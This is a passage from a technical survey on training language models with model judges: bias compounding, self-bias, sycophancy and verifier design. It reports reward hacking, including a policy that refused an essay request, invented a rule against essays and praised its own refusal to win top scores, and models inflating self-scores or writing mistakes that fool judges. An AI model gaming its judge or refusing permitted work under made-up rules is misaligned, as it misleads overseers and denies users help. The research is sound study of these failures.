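A judge might score answers from 0 to 1 and add 0.05 for a trait that is otherwise unrelated to the score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A trait that starts in 20% of answers reaches 29% after one round, 40% after two, 53% after three and 97% after ten.

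This compounding happens only if each round starts from the previous round's model and the penalty measures drift from that model. The penalty then limits the drift in each round but not the total drift, so three rounds at $\beta=0.1$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta=0.033$. If every round started from the original model, with the same judge and the same $\beta$, the share would be 29% after each round.

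A trait can also spread even when it lowers the average reward, because the exponential gives the most weight to the highest scores. Suppose 90% of answers with the trait score 0.4 and the other 10% score 0.9, while every answer without it scores 0.6. The trait lowers the average reward by 0.15, yet at $\beta=0.1$ its odds roughly double.

Irrelevant traits gain most when the candidates are about equally good. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each answer against the others in its group:

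$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers deserve 0.70 each, and the judge adds 0.02 to the two that contain bold text. Those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, as large a signal as if half the answers had been right and half wrong. Now suppose two answers deserve 0.90 and two deserve 0.50, with bold text in one of each. The bold answers' average advantage is only 0.05, so the pull towards bold text is 20 times weaker. DPO, which ignores the size of the difference in scores, has a similar weakness. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike in quality, a fixed bias in the judge can therefore supply more of the training signal.

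### Scores that rise during self-revision

The effect of repeated self-judging is easiest to see in self-refinement, where a model revises an answer using its own feedback and its weights stay the same. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translating sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English. Each model marked the errors in its translation, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it gave that version a better score. A perfect translation scored 0, each major error took off 5 points, and the lowest possible score was −25. The paper defines self-bias as the average score a model gave its translations minus their true quality.

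A human rater checked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after ten revisions. GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at first and by 14.6 at the end. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, close to the largest possible. The rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. One original sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's translation described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. GPT-4 kept that mistake through two revisions and raised its own score from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both times.

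Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge, because a rule that keeps only higher-scoring versions also keeps those whose scores are too high by chance. The same problem affects another of the study's results, which Xu and colleagues present as evidence about self-rewarding training. When Llama-2-7B picked the translation it rated highest out of 32, it overrated that translation by 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 points for a single translation. But if a judge with no bias towards any kind of answer scores 32 equally good answers with random errors of about 5 points, the top score will overstate quality by about 10 points on average.

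A different experiment gives better evidence that models really do favor their own wording. Xu and colleagues took 100 translations from a separate translation system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase them. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the originals. Paraphrasing made the translations worse by an automatic measure, but all three models then either overrated them or rated them more generously than before, relative to their quality. The experiment involved no selection, so lucky scores can't explain the change.

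Judge and human scores diverged similarly in a study of essay editing with many more human raters. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used one model as both author and judge for 23 college application essays over five rounds of editing. Three people rated each version using the judge's rubric. GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

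The researchers also gave the essays to a second copy of GPT-3.5 that had not seen the editing conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This means the inflation came mostly from the shared conversation, not from a fixed preference for GPT-3.5's prose. It might not appear in training that shows the judge each answer separately.

### Length and formatting after training

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured how a bias in the labels affects a trained policy. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they used three reward models to label five answers and paired the best with the worst. They trained Gemma-2-9B with one round of DPO on each reward model's pairs, then counted stylistic features in its answers to MT-Bench questions. The brackets show the share of labelled pairs, excluding ties, in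 which the winner had more of the feature than the loser.

| Labels from | Length in characters | Bold markers | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 14.8 | 7.8 | 0.42 |
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 1,538 (55%) | 21.2 (65%) | 8.6 (56%) | 0.50 (68%) |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 1,612 (63%) | 18.6 (67%) | 7.9 (57%) | 0.24 (52%) |
| INF (70 billion) | 1,669 (51%) | 19.8 (67%) | 8.1 (55%) | 0.39 (65%) |

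Bold text fits the account of a judge's bias spreading to the policy. About two-thirds of the winning answers had more of it than the losing ones, and its use rose by 26% to 43%. Length fits less well. The largest reward model chose the longer answer only 51% of the time, yet answers from the policy trained with it grew the most, by 26%. The 51% figure doesn't measure how much longer the winning answers were, and DPO often lengthens answers, so the growth may have had little to do with the judge's preference. Under the same reward model, exclamation marks became slightly rarer even though most winning answers had more of them.

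These figures describe a single round with fixed reward models. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, by Ren, Guo and colleagues, treats repeated rounds as iterated learning, a theory of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The paper predicts that a model's existing biases will grow from one generation to the next, and its experiment on answer length, which used DPO on the model's own outputs, supported this. The lengthening answers in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop fit the same pattern.

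### Sycophancy, political lean and overconfidence

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length bias, because agreeing with a user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. For example, the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that favoured the opposite.

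The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B against each rubric with GRPO and compared the two policies in each pair. The average difference in inappropriate agreement grew throughout training:

| Training step | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end of training, policies trained to favour particular values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% under a neutral rubric. The gap was small, but it had grown by roughly a quarter of a point per 100 steps, with no sign of levelling off, and all 20 pairs differed in the expected direction. However, the researchers had searched for values likely to cause the problem. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went both ways.

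Preference training does not always increase sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. OLMo 3, however, became more sycophantic on all three benchmarks during preference training, and its agreement with users' opinions rose by another 11.7 points in a final stage that used checkable rewards.

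Evidence on political and social bias is thin, and most of it comes from models that imitate their own text without any judge:

- Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, leaned further to the right with each round of training on its own political writing.
- In an experiment with politicians' tweets, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that political lean grew when the original human data leaned moderately left, reversed when it leaned moderately right, and shrank when it was extreme in either direction.
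- Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, repeatedly trained models on synthetic text using a dataset of short biographies, and report that social bias can increase before text quality clearly declines.

Commercial chat models often lean further left than their base models, but *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) warns that the difference may be an artefact. Base models often answer political questions incoherently, which could hide a lean they already had.

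Overconfidence also increases without self-feedback. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on rewards from known answers raised its average confidence on AIME problems from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the model became overconfident even when it was wrong. A rise in confidence under self-rewarding is therefore weak evidence that self-rewarding caused it, unless researchers also measure the rise under rewards from known answers. Rewards taken from a model's own probabilities are a special case because they reinforce confidence directly.

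### Amplification, inheritance and narrowing

Three different processes can increase a bias, though people often call any increase amplification. In amplification, the bias gets stronger with training. In inheritance, the policy copies a bias that the judge or teacher already has. In narrowing, the policy's answers become less varied as its most common kind of answer replaces the others.

A trait that starts as a minority habit can tell them apart:

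| Process | Trait that starts in 20% of answers | If developers reverse the judge's preference | Variety in other respects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | Keeps rising, past its level in the judge's own answers | The trait falls | Can stay the same |
| Inheritance | Moves to the judge's level and stops | The trait moves to the new judge's level | Can stay the same |
| Narrowing | Falls as the majority takes over | No change | Falls |

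For example, a confidence reward that squares the odds between two kinds of answer reduces a trait from 20% of answers to 6% in one round, while the biased judge described earlier raises it to 29%. If most answers had the trait at the start, narrowing and amplification would both make it more common, which would hide the difference.

The test is less clear when the policy judges itself, because the judge's own level of the trait changes with each round. Developers can then give the same pairs of answers to the current judge and to a frozen copy of the original. If both choose answers with the trait equally often, a constant preference has compounded over the rounds. If the current judge chooses them more often, it has become more biased too.

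In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) amplified a model's traits without narrowing the range of its outputs. They gave Qwen3-4B a trait such as superstitious optimism, then trained it repeatedly with DPO. The preferred response in each pair came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, which imitates a judge that always prefers the newest version. In many runs the trait grew from round to round, sometimes nearly to its maximum. The number of plausible ways for the model to continue a sentence rose at first and fell only in the runs where the text became incoherent.

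Models most clearly inherit biases from other models in distillation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. Other models then learned ordinary tasks from the trained models and picked up their political preferences, even though the material for these tasks contained no explicit opinion questions.

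The teachers themselves showed amplification in a narrower sense, since their answers were more lopsided than their training data. If 70% of the examples gave the Democratic answer, a model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions it had trained on. This happened with every training method and without repeated rounds or a judge. The effect was stronger when training ended with DPO than with GRPO, perhaps because GRPO's signal fades once a model's sampled answers agree. Training with DPO on a balanced set of examples also left an existing preference largely in place, and removing a strong one took a clear majority of examples from the other side.

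A reward model can acquire a bias that its human raters did not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that features such as padding correlated on average +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models but −0.12 with people's choices. Winning answers in the training data happened to contain more of these features, so the models learned to rely on them.

### What stops a bias from growing

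In Roe and colleagues' experiments, restarting each round from the original model usually prevented a trait from growing. With DPO, the trait grew in only one configuration, and it stopped growing after the second round. When each new model instead imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly persisted or faded, and in one case the trait held steady for 20 rounds. When the models imitated free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Many rounds are therefore not enough for a bias to compound, because the changes to the model's weights also have to carry over from one round to the next.

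Even where imitation strengthened a trait, the effect was fragile and the text usually became less coherent. One model with a good-luck trait ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis, and the growth did not recur in ten repeats of that run with different random seeds. Repeated DPO is more worrying because it strengthened traits reliably and the text stayed mostly readable, though the sentences became much shorter. However, these experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait. The preference for newer answers was also built in, whereas a real judge might give an extreme trait low scores long before it dominated the answers.

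Giving the judge different information from the writer can also help. In Pan and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 played both roles, and the gap between its scores and people's was no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. When they saw the same number, even just one each, the scores were inflated. GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and people rated its later essays as improving. Similarly, Llama-2-70B's self-bias in translation levelled off after about five revisions, while the self-bias of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions kept growing.

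Sharing weights between writer and judge adds another risk because training changes both. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how such a model can raise its reward either by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. Without a safeguard, it can end up approving almost everything. A frozen judge can't become more lenient, but the effects of any fixed bias still compound from round to round.

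Developers who know which trait to watch can counteract it directly, as Wu and colleagues did for length in Meta-Rewarding. But suppressing one irrelevant feature can increase another. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the 2-billion-parameter reward model's scores, Gemma's answers became shorter than before training, at 1,194 characters, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.42 to 0.66, compared with 0.50 without the penalty.

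An external check can correct biases that nobody has identified. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own feedback with feedback from a program that had access to a correct translation. The program reported the location, type and severity of each error but not how to fix it. All three models then improved their translations from round to round, and their self-bias was much lower. GPT-4 corrected the sentence about the mice in two revisions, and the score humans gave the sentence rose from −11 to −1.

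Checking only some of the answers can be enough. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment with majority-vote rewards in which true answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems, but not when the problems were picked at random.

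## Making the judge more accurate or more independent

Developers can use known answers to train the judge as well as to correct a policy directly. They hope the judge will then be more accurate where no answers are known. Other remedies combine several judges, give the judge outside information, or limit the damage from its mistakes.

### Training judges on known answers

A verdict can be right or wrong, so reinforcement learning can train a judge much as it trains a model to solve math problems. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two Llama models this way on 22,000 pairs of answers. For 5,000 math problems, the worse answer was a wrong solution. For 17,000 requests from real users, a model produced the worse answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, so the answer was fluent but didn't address the original request. The judge wrote out its reasoning,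 chose an answer, and earned a reward of 1 if it chose the better one. Judges that reason in writing are often called generative verifiers.

These results are for the 70-billion-parameter judge. PPE is a large benchmark with one part based on known answers and another on human votes.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (known answers) | 65.7% | 72.9% |
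| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 48.6% | 60.0% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 82.7% |
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| PPE Preference (human votes) | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The judge became much better at finding mistakes, including in programming. Its accuracy there rose from 59.6% to 66.0%, although none of the training labels came from running code. Its agreement with people hardly changed. The 8-billion-parameter judge, however, improved by about 4 points on both parts of PPE, so this kind of training may help with human preferences only when the judge starts out weak.

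Training a judge to be consistent did not make it more accurate. When the researchers rewarded the smaller judge only for being right in both orders, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%. The share of pairs it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, but the share it got wrong in both orders rose by 3.3. Its average accuracy in a single order fell from 58.8% to 58.3%.

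In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own principles for each prompt before criticising and scoring the answers. The training reward was 1 when the judge gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. DeepSeek-GRM scored 64.7% on the human-preference part of the PPE benchmark and 59.8% on the known-answer part, compared with 64.2% and 58.8% for an ordinary prompted judge. Its scores rose to 67.2% and 63.2% when it judged each case 32 times and a second model helped filter out poor judgements. Most of the gain came from repetition, which means that using the judge in training takes far more computation.

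Judging can also be one skill among many in a general-purpose model. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mix of ordinary conversation and correct judgements by GPT-4o. They then used DPO to teach it to prefer its own correct judgements to its wrong ones on cases where GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent. The resulting model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for Qwen's standard chat version, and did about as well in conversation. Its accuracy rose from 87.5% to 98.8% on reasoning questions and stayed at 96.6% on ordinary chat.

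Learning to judge may also help a model solve problems. Chen and colleagues found that better solvers do not automatically become better judges, but they report that training models to decide whether their own solutions matched known answers improved the models' reasoning.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

Yu and colleagues tested this on one of their company's internal models. Labels from their judge produced a better policy than labels from GPT-4o, which scored 86.7% on RewardBench. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison on a private model.

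*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a more systematic test with a less encouraging result. The researchers treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as ground truth. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, used the judges to train policies, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies. In the table, an agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

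| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| The same, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from rewards alone | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

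Of the five judges, the 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement and the rubric judge had the highest, yet the policies trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge ended with much higher scores than those trained with the rubric judge. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor predictor of training results.

However, the high scores did not reflect good answers. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about habits, a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge refused, made up a rule against writing essays, and added a note approving its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave this response 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected 100 of the policy's answers and found the same trick throughout. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time.

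### Judges from other model families

A judge from another model family may detect mistakes that the policy's own family tends to make. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* tests this with 37 models on nine tasks, measuring how much filtering by a judge improves accuracy.

Gains were largest when the judge and the writer came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged itself. Among pairs from different families, judges accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike. Reasoning models may gain little from judging themselves because they have already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

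Some of the advantage of using a judge from another family may come from differences in skill. A strong model that judges other families will mostly judge weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot than its own. In Jain's competition-mathematics experiment, a stronger judge from another family helped slightly and a weaker one did slight harm, so using a different family does not make up for a lack of skill. It also does not guarantee protection during training, since Zhou's policy learned to write mistakes that fooled judges from several families.

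### Weighting many weak verifiers

An average of many judges gives the bad ones as much influence as the good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed a method called Weaver that gives more weight to the reliable ones. They combined 33 judges and reward models, which they call verifiers, to choose among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote to each question. These are the average results on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

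| Method of choosing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten highly ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect check | 91.9% |

Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the answers are correct, and let $d_i$ be verifier $i$'s true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If the verifiers' errors are independent, any agreement beyond chance must come from their shared ability to recognise correct answers. The covariance of two verifiers, which is the share of answers both accept minus the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated, is then

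$$C_{ij}=\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j$$

Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to find all three values of $d$:

$$d_1=\sqrt{\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{\pi(1-\pi)\,C_{23}}}$$

If half the answers are correct and the covariances are $C_{12}=0.06$, $C_{13}=0.03$ and $C_{23}=0.02$, the formula gives $d_1=0.6$, $d_2=0.4$ and $d_3=0.2$. If the first verifier accepts 60% of all answers, its true-positive rate must be 0.9 and its false-positive rate 0.3, so its acceptance triples the odds that an answer is correct. Weaver fits all the verifiers at once and multiplies the odds by the corresponding factor for each verifier's verdict.

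The equations would fit equally well if every $d$ were negative, so the method must assume that most verifiers do better than chance. It also needs some labels to estimate $\pi$ and to set the score that counts as acceptance. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used known answers to about 1% of the questions for this. In one comparison, using 5% instead raised accuracy from 84.5% to 87.5%. They had also used labelled training questions to exclude reward models that did no better than chance, so the full procedure needs labels beyond the 1%.

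Shared errors distort the method's estimates because it counts them as shared skill. Suppose the second and third verifiers both overrate polished answers, which raises $C_{23}$ from 0.02 to 0.10. The formula's estimates for the three verifiers then change from 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.27, 0.89 and 0.45, so the best verifier appears to be the worst.

Weaver's verifiers gave unusually varied scores, with an average correlation of about 0.03, whereas the errors of Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The two figures measure different things, but they may help explain why Weaver gained so much more from combining its verifiers. Even so, each additional verifier helped less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They used Weaver only to choose among finished answers. A policy trained against it could learn to exploit the mistakes that its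 verifiers share.

### Showing the verifier a correct solution

A model that misses an error in a solution can often find it with a correct solution alongside. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use this to train a verifier without human feedback or a stronger model:

1. Qwen3-8B attempts a hard problem.
2. The same model, now with a reference solution, judges the attempt and explains what is wrong.
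3. A copy without the reference judges the same attempt. Training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards those of the version that has the reference.
4. The copy also earns a reward when its verdict on the attempt is correct.

After training, the verifier works without references. When it rejects a solution, the model revises it using the verifier's explanation, for up to 20 rounds. On hard math problems, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest science questions, it was 21.0% with the trained verifier and 2.1% with the untrained one. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped just slightly, since a label of "wrong" does not show where the error is.

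The trained verifier was also harder to exploit. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained one were three to five times as likely to be correct.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that writes the solutions, letting it revise them with the verifier's feedback and rewarding it when the final answer matched the known one. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard math problems, measured without the verifier, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Extending ordinary training produced no gain. But most of the improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. Across both levels of difficulty, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the model used its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier. Known answers supplied the reward in both cases,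 so neither is self-rewarding. Whether the method works for code or open-ended writing is an open question.

### What external checks can and cannot check

External checks are more reliable than a model's opinion, but each covers only part of what makes an answer good:

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer is right | Faulty reasoning and lucky guesses |
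| Unit tests | A program works on the tested inputs | Faults on other inputs |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Every step of a formal proof is valid | A formal statement that differs from the intended question |
| Calculator, code interpreter or search | A particular calculation or claim holds up | Anything the judge doesn't think to check |
| Human labels | Raters approve of the answer | Faults the raters cannot see |

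Lucky guesses can be common. In a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered each question in GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, 100 times. Only 28% of its answers were right, little better than guessing, yet it got 95% of the questions right at least once. Checking answers only against a key would reward all the lucky guesses, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

Tools help only a judge that uses them well: in *AgentHorizon*'s tests, they made one judge more accurate and another less so.

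Small samples of human labels can reveal common failures but not rare ones. If raters check 100 accepted answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Limiting the damage

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* found that a penalty for drift from the starting model did not prevent reward hacking in training with non-reasoning judges. The penalty limits how far a policy moves, but the judge's scores still determine the direction. Larger judges delayed reward hacking and allowed the policy to reach higher peak performance first, which gives developers more time to stop training.

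Stopping early requires a measure that the policy has not learned to fool. A second model judge may not be enough, as the fake refusals showed. In that experiment, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Reading a few answers would have revealed the trick, but someone watching only the scores might have taken the jump for a breakthrough.

Developers can also update the judge as the policy changes. The researchers tried adding instructions aimed at the fake refusals, but gpt-oss-120b still accepted the refusals. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest mistakes, with known answers as labels, looks more promising. After a model had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, Wu and Raghunathan trained a new verifier for it, which raised the model's accuracy significantly. They did not test whether retraining can keep up with a policy over many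 rounds. Retraining on the judge's own verdicts is riskier, since the meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding soon pushed scores towards the maximum.

### A worked audit

Suppose developers want to train a chat model on its own verdicts, with questions that include mathematics and science as well as requests for advice. Before they start, they set aside four things:

- **1,000 questions with known answers**, for testing every round. They never use these to train the policy or adjust the judge.
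- **500 more questions with known answers**, which they leave untouched until the end. Choosing the best of several rounds on the same questions favours rounds that were merely lucky.
- **200 open-ended requests**, for which people will compare the new model's answers with the original model's without knowing which is which.
- **A frozen copy of the original model**, to serve as a fixed judge.

After each round, the policy answers the 1,000 questions and the current judge accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the key. The developers then compare the verdicts with the key. These are invented results:

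| Round | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 1 | 56% | 67% | 92% | 35% | 77% |
| 2 | 58% | 76% | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| 3 | 57% | 86% | 96% | 72% | 64% |

The round 1 results look good. With 1,000 questions, chance could explain a change in accuracy of less than about 4 points, so the 6-point rise is probably real. The small rise in the false-positive rate may be due to chance.

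The developers should stop after round 2 and return to the model from round 1. The judge accepts 9 percentage points more of the answers in round 2, but accuracy has risen by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The judge has also become less reliable, because its false-positive rate has risen from 35% to 50%, which is far too much to be chance. The warning sign is that approval and the false-positive rate climb while accuracy stays flat or falls.

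The developers can use the frozen judge to decide what to fix. If it also accepts about half of round 2's wrong answers, the policy has learned to write more convincing mistakes, and the judge needs training on those mistakes. If it accepts only about a third, the current judge has become more lenient, and the developers could use the frozen one instead.

An average true-positive rate can hide a subject in which the judge rejects correct answers, and those rejections can teach the policy to refuse questions in that subject. The developers should therefore calculate the rate for each subject. They should also have the policy answer some questions several times. If filtering improves accuracy across all questions but not among answers to the same question, the judge is only separating easy questions from hard ones. A parallel run with randomly shuffled verdicts would show how much of the gain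 doesn't come from the judge, which matters especially for Qwen models.

Accuracy on the questions with known answers is a poor measure of the quality of advice, so people compare the answers to the 200 open-ended requests. If the judge increasingly prefers the new model and people do not, training should stop even if accuracy on the other questions is still rising. With 200 comparisons the margin of error is about 7 points, so a 55% preference for the new model is not clear evidence of improvement. The raters should also read the highest-scoring answers, where tricks like the fake refusals are most likely to appear. Once the developers have chosen a model, they test it on the 500 untouched questions and report that result.
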